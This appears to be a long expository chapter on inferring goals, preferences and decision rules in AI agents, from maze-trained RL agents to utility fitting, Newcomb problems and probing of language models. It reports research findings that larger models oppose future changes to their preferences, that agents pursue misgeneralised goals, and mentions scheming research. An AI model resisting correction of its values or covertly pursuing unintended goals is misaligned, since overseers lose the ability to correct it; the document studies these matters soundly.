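Outcome devaluation revealed what a rat's lever pressing depended on by changing the value of the food. With a simulated mouse, it is easier to change where the food is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

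Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities but seemed to pursue the wrong goal.

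In the training levels, an agent seeking the coin would make the same moves as one trying to reach the end. The researchers also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall, and further tests suggested that it was simply moving right. Like the learner in Hayden and Niv's scheme, the program had an actor and a critic. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin, based on location, so the program's two parts did not share a goal.

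An observer who only counted coins could easily have been misled into thinking that the standard agent wanted them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that this agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, trained with a method designed to fix the problem, turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

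More varied training often prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them in the rest of it. These agents were trained on a single game several years ago, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But if two goals always coincide in training, observers cannot tell from an agent's behaviour there which one it has, however capable the agent is.

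An agent that wanted the coin, but was convinced that it was always at the end of the level, would also run past it after it was moved. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether the goal or the belief was at fault. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence against the false-belief explanation, because their agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

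### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer could predict an agent whose goal is already known. They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. Even under these assumptions, its choices in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

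Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Suppose it has learned the following facts about every 100 patients:

| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with good blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| 60 with poor blood pressure | 20 | 20 |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Treatment B may not be the better choice for them, although it looks like it, because patients whose blood pressure was already good may be fitter, or differ in some other way that helps B to work. The observer does not know what the AI believes would happen to the other 60, and everything the observer has seen fits either of two opposite beliefs. The AI might believe that all 60 would recover with A and none with B, in which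 case it expects 80 recoveries with A and 40 with B, and chooses A. Or it might believe the reverse, in which case it expects 20 with A and 100 with B, and chooses B.

Prediction becomes possible when the new conditions were common in the old environment. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients had started with good blood pressure, and B had cured all 90 while A had cured 45. The AI would expect at least 90 recoveries with B and at most 55 with A, so the other ten patients could not change its choice. Bellot and colleagues derived the exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way, and showed that watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range of beliefs it might hold. If the agent knows that the environment has changed but nobody knows how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

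These limits assume that the observer has identified the right goal. The medical AI might instead be pursuing its own idea of health, which usually matched recovery during training. The observer can still make some weaker predictions if they know how closely the two matched, but Bellot and colleagues show that no prediction about the new environment follows from the data if the observer knows nothing about the connection.

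### What general competence implies

Three of the same researchers also worked on *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which has a more encouraging result. It proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment. This world model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Richens and colleagues use a policy and a set of goals to find the world model.

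The agent in the theorem takes instructions that describe a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences. Suppose a simulated mouse can push a door that opens with some fixed probability. An experimenter lets it choose between turning left and then having the door open on at most 60 of 100 pushes, or turning right and then having it open on more than 60. A mouse that is good at such tasks will usually pick the more likely alternative, so its first turn indicates whether the probability is above or below about 60%. Repeating the test with thresholds other than 60 narrows down the probability.

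If P is the true probability of some transition, the method's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The number n is the longest sequence of goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for sequences of 11 goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. The agent may still know very little about rare events, because for something that happens once in 10,000 tries, the limit on the error for 101 goals is about 0.0015, or 15 times the true probability.

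The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other and see the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their environment. The agent may also not need to be as competent as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence requirement, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

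Long sequences of goals are essential, though. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal any of these probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The mouse in the corridor makes only one move, so it may have no world model.

This goes further than Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts entirely at random. Richens and colleagues recover facts about the real environment, which is possible only because the agent succeeds in it. Their result is also consistent with the medical AI case. The recovered model describes the effects of the agent's own actions in the environment as it is, and Bellot and colleagues assumed the AI knew those effects. The model need not include what would happen if something else changed the patients'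 blood pressure, because an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other.

Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the policy, but that the agent may not use it to plan. An agent could store the right response to every instruction without predicting anything, like the machine that chose between holidays using a long ranked list. An outsider could still work out the transition probabilities from the agent's responses. Since the experimenter supplies the goals, the method also doesn't show what the agent would pursue without instructions.

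## Language models asked to choose: utilities and decision theories read from answers

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually with further training to act as an assistant. An observer had to infer the simulated mouse's goal from its movements, but researchers can ask a language model to choose between almost any two outcomes they can describe, and can do so thousands of times. However, usually nothing depends on the answer. Unlike a starling, which has to fly if it chooses to, a model that picks a kayak over a horse doesn't receive either one.

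### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative pairs.

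They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the function that gave the monkeys' choice probabilities. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 79% of the time. The scale of these utilities therefore depends on how consistent the answers are. If a model always gives the same answer, the two outcomes will look far apart, even if the model would give up very little to get one of them.

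The larger models gave more coherent answers. One test looked for circular preferences, like the worms' preferences among three odours. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models became more capable.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility fitted to a lottery matched the expected utility of its prizes. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as those of an election's possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

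The content of the rankings attracted more attention. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models ranked coercive power lower but were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences. Their utilities were also more similar to one another than those of smaller models, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

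The figure of ten lives for one needs careful interpretation. The researchers fitted a curve to each country, with N as the number of lives saved:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap in b / a). A gap of 2.3 with a slope of 1 gives a rate of about ten, and so does a gap of 0.46 with a slope of 0.2. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of lives.

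Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also trained probes to read the utilities from the networks' internal activity. The answers alone show that a utility function summarises the models' choices well, as one did for the worm's choices between two foods. Critics have since tested whether the ranking stays the same when the questions change, and whether it affects anything else the model does.

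### When the model may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives from different countries. The model again valued lives from some countries above others when it answered on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal but would still favour some countries in decisions that allow no neutral answer. Alternatively, the forced choice may turn a trivial leaning into a ranking. We cannot tell from the fitted utilities which explanation is right, because a slight but consistent leaning produces the same answers as a strong one.

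Mazeika and colleagues had already found that some forced answers reflect indifference. When two outcomes were close in utility, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the utilities fit better. But averaging only reveals indifference when the model favours a letter. GPT-4o's ranking of countries remained after averaging, although the model gave a neutral answer when it was allowed to.

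The same problem arose in a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025). Every model always chose the "balanced" option over the selfish and altruistic ones, so the researchers removed that option.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how the option to abstain affects the match between the values models state and the values their choices imply. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in the abstract. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around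 zero or below. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers discarded neutral answers and some models gave almost no others. But the same model can evidently look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow.

The evidence on the effect of wording is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of a survey's answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Both results could be right, because fitting a utility to many comparisons averages out quirks that can change a single survey answer.

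### Making an outcome better

A utility function should also predict how a model's choices change when an outcome improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They checked the resulting seven-step ladders and kept 100. They then had models choose between every step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a stronger version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a weaker version over that statement.

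When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But against the unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went down. Several of the models came from families that were current in early 2026:

| Model | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
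| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence rose when the models could reason before answering, but it did not rise steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family. It also varied by topic. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 passed every test about saving lives and species but only 47% of those about religion.

The test is strict, since losing one more trial out of 20 at a higher step counts as a failure, though most sequences followed a steady trend fairly closely. It is also lenient, because a model that ignored the differences between steps would pass, just as a worm that ignored its food would pass the economists' test. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's choices changed little from step to step, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to those differences.

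Models also have trouble keeping numerical judgements about other people consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one for the other. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

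### Working for a preferred outcome

Dawkins measured how much a hen wants something by how hard it will work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models judged the paired entries without knowing which version each came from.

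Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Other changes to the prompt had clear effects:

| Change to the prompt | Share of contests won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

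So the models could write better, and the judges could recognize the improvement. Larger gaps in utility did not improve their work, and neither did letting them reason before writing essays. The models wrote no better when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when offered no prize.

This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities did not motivate better writing, but it does not show that they never affect behaviour. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, although the harmful outcomes were equally hypothetical and did make the writing worse. They may also have learned that the quality of their work should not depend on who benefits, as we expect of a translator. Zhou and Ackerman report that, in an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task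 performance. They did not test the most capable models of the time.

Utilities fitted to a model's answers can also fail to predict its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, when no later moves could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

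### Separating willingness from ability

If a model performs poorly, it may be unable to do better or may not be using the skills it has. MacDermott and colleagues' score for the mouse cannot distinguish these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by measuring a model's skills separately. They define goal-directedness behaviourally, as the tendency to use available capabilities towards a given goal:

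GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its skills allow, even if that is not very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2.

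The researchers first gave the model the single job of estimating a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by a builder who made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave the achievable performance. Suppose there are four blocks. Two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If the simulation predicts 16.6 centimetres from the model's measuring skill, but its towers average 15.8, then

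GD = (15.8 − 15) / (16.6 − 15) = 0.5

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their skills, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Each model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

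The method assumes that the experimenter has measured every relevant skill. Remembering to measure carefully while also planning a tower may be a separate skill, and a model that lacks it would wrongly appear unwilling. Like the test for world models, the score covers only goals the experimenter supplies.

### Newcomb's problem

An observer needs to know a chooser's decision rule as well as its utilities to predict its choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect to happen, given that one takes it. The two agree in most situations, because an action is usually evidence only of its own effects. They recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

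In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the player cares only about money. Evidential decision theory compares

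one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

and recommends taking one. Causal decision theory points out that the choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the million is there, the comparison becomes

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Both theories use the same utilities and disagree only about which probabilities to use.

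Under a third theory, functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, including wherever someone else has predicted or copied that procedure. Such an agent would also take one box here. The theory's supporters are especially common on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

### What models say about it

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a benchmark of Newcomb-like questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing.

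An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, put Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, however, more favoured taking both boxes (about 39%) than taking one.

The test then cut the million to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected amounts become

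one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001 + $1,000 = $1,010.01

All three theories now recommend taking both boxes, unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both. Evidential decision theory requires that switch at 99% accuracy, though the test's author thought the models that switched had not been reasoning from principle. Grok worked out roughly the same amounts and still took one box, which none of the theories supports for a player who cares only about money. The other models that kept to one box may have assumed a perfect predictor. Each model gave only a few answers, so the test does little to resolve these puzzles.

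Training can change which theory a model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment from August 2026 with Kimi K2.6, in which the model played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, the average scores are

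cooperate: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47

defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

Training therefore rewards defection, even though copies that all defect end up worse off than copies that all cooperate. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way.

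### Why the stated theory may not be the rule

The Kimi experiment links what a model does in training to what it says about decision theory, but the link depends heavily on how the question is worded. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating with a twin is irrational, up from none before. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it always said no. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 trials. They may use that theory when they choose, or they may only be repeating what they have read about it.

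A better test would vary the situation and watch the choice. In Kimi's game, let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Given each action, the expected scores are

cooperate: r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

defect: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 2r

An evidential player that cares only about its own points should cooperate when r is above 75%, while a causal player with the same goal should never cooperate. But a causal player that valued the other player's points as much as its own would cooperate at every r. As with the cheese-hating mouse, an observer who sees only cooperation can explain it by either the goal or the decision rule. Choices at several values of r would distinguish these three players.

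*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. This suggests that they cooperated because the choices were correlated, not because they favoured copies. Telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so a model's use of the word reveals little about the decision rule it follows. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity was how often two models gave the same answers to Newcomb-like questions.

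### What does ChatGPT want?

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald discussed interpretationism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) as a reply to the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, a chatbot has whatever desires are ascribed to it in the best overall interpretation of its behaviour.

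Interpretationism makes the question easier to investigate, since nobody has to find a desire inside the network first. But a fitted utility function does not automatically amount to a set of desires, because the best interpretation has to cover all the behaviour. GPT-4o ranks countries when forced to choose, but declares all lives equal if allowed to. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly, but much harder when the prompt asked them to. A desire to do what the user asks explains this pattern better than a desire to save people of one nationality. An interpretationist could still ascribe a weak preference between countries if it showed up in other decisions, such as which charities a model recommends.

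Philosophers who think a desire requires more than a pattern of choices will want evidence about the network's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A model could have rich representations of the world without any stable disposition to change it.

It is also unclear whether fitted utilities describe the network or a character it is playing. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model is best understood as playing roles, and that the helpful assistant is only one of the many characters it can produce. An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues gives this some support. They told one version of Llama to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's,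 but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. A single network can therefore fit very different utility functions, and the one that researchers find without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character.

Even then, the utilities would matter. If the assistant character is stable, its preferences could predict what the system does in use, whether or not the network has any other preferences. Ajayi and colleagues cite research suggesting that such characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network. But an observer could use the role-play reading to explain away any inconsistency as a change of character, just as hunger could be used in the hummingbird studies. To avoid this problem, defenders of the reading need to say in advance which prompts produce which character and what that character will choose.

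### The lesson of the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In the best-known reversal, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that much of its signing imitated its teachers or followed their prompts.

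Summerfield and colleagues were writing about scheming, and their criticisms apply only partly to the research on preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to many choices and tested them on held-out choices, so they did not rely on anecdotes. The warning about human traits is more relevant, because calling GPT-4o "selfish" goes well beyond its answers to forced-choice questions. The forced choice could also have an effect like that of Nim's teachers if it draws out a ranking that the model would not otherwise express.

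Unlike the ape researchers, AI researchers can repeat a conversation thousands of times, changing only one phrase. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, compared 8,400 pairs of prompts that differed only in the promised outcome.

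## Looking inside artificial agents for a goal

If a system that behaves as though it has a goal contains something corresponding to that goal, it should be easiest to find in an artificial neural network, because researchers can read and change every number the network computes. They have found maps and plans inside several networks, but have had less success finding what makes a network pursue one outcome rather than another.

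### Probes and patching

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can test whether the activations carry certain information, such as whether a picture shows a cat. They record the activations for many pictures, label each recording and train a probe to predict the labels. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. If the probe also predicts the labels of new recordings, the activations carry the information.

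A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, just as a neuron can track the value of a juice without influencing the monkey's choice. A flexible probe may also compute the information itself from simpler features, so researchers often compare it with a probe that gets only the network's raw input. A probe may also rely on activity unrelated to the information. Suppose one unit of the network carries a signal mixed with noise, and another carries the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a unit that carries no signal.

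Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second and checks whether the second output changes to match the first. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled a language model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Restoring the original activations in certain middle layers brought the answer back. The researchers then retrained the relevant layer to produce "Rome", and the model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, as a person who believed the tower was in Rome would.

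Researchers can also steer a network by adding a chosen pattern, or direction, to its activations. The direction that a probe reads often steers the network poorly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven methods meant to steer a language model towards correct answers, several based on a probe for correctness. The methods changed the model's output but did not consistently improve its accuracy, though the tests were small.

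*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers an explanation. In its tests, a direction's effect on behaviour depended mainly on how closely it matched the difference in average activity between two kinds of input, such as true and false statements. The probes' directions scored between 0.25 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The experimenters could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions with the same amount of side effects, but this did not make up for the poor match. A direction that scores 0.35 and allows a push 1.4 times as hard should have about half the effect of pushing along the difference in averages itself (0.35 × 1.4 = 0.49).

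### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes and patching in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid drawn in text symbols, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly in writing before each step. They had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model then backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, as did the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking. Those failures would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked skill or lacked a goal.

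With the whole grid visible, the model made very few mistakes on small or open grids. On grids without inner walls, every step was on a shortest route, but in mazes without loops only 67% of steps were. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore showed no sign of a substitute goal like that of the simulated mouse, which had learned to go to the top right corner.

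A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key 67% of the time.

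Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The attraction was fairly weak, since 97% of moves in the grids without a door were still right. An observer who saw only the moves could explain the attraction by giving keys a small positive utility, or by supposing that the model sometimes expected the key to be useful.

### The decoded map

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7%, while a linear probe reached 39.1%.

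The resulting map was blurred. The probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it gave the highest probability of being the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Someone who takes a wrong turn because their map is out of date is still trying to reach their destination. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made:

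| Grid size | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from inaccurate representations and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Their analysis improves on behavioural scores such as the one for the mouse, which cannot separate these two causes.

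However, the figure probably overstates how many mistakes the map explains. Any inaccurate map makes some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. In mazes without loops, where usually only one direction is right, the figure was 37.4%.

The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map at every size. If the map captured the model's beliefs exactly and the model acted on them, the moves should fit the map better, so some of the map's errors must come from the probe. Arghal and colleagues point out that they had reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

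The researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for random guesses. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line and a decoder can learn this pattern. Larger decoders did no better overall, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the grids itself.

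Reasoning seemed to shift the agent's internal representation from the broader picture to the next step. After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to about 60%, and plans of five or more moves were harder to decode.

### When patching changes nothing

The patching experiments were much less encouraging. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They kept the pairs the model solved, then copied activations from its run on one grid into its run on the other, at three layers and four places in the text, including those where the probes had decoded the map. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's move.

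Copying the activations at every layer did change the move. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input, so we can learn little from this result about where the model stores the information or how it uses it.

The model may use the decoded map despite these failures. Each layer can read the grid again, so the original position may remain elsewhere in the model after an experimenter changes one layer. But the map that the probe reads from a single layer could also be a by-product of whatever selects the moves. Until someone finds a narrower change that redirects the model, the evidence that it acts on this map is mostly correlational.

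### Redirecting a mouse

Researchers have had more success with smaller networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

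Mini and colleagues found that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted where the mouse would go with 82.4% accuracy. Even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, including cheese behind a wall. A utility function based only on cheese and steps would not capture this effect.

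About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 sheet of activations laid out like the maze. Copying in the 11 channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

Mini and colleagues then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it. Subtracting the activation pattern that cheese produced made the mouse less likely to seek cheese, but adding more of it had no effect.

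This is good evidence that the network used the channels. But the researchers seem to have changed something closer to a belief than a desire, since neither edit made the mouse seek anything other than cheese. The mouse behaved as though the cheese were somewhere else, and subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

### Tracing a plan through Sokoban

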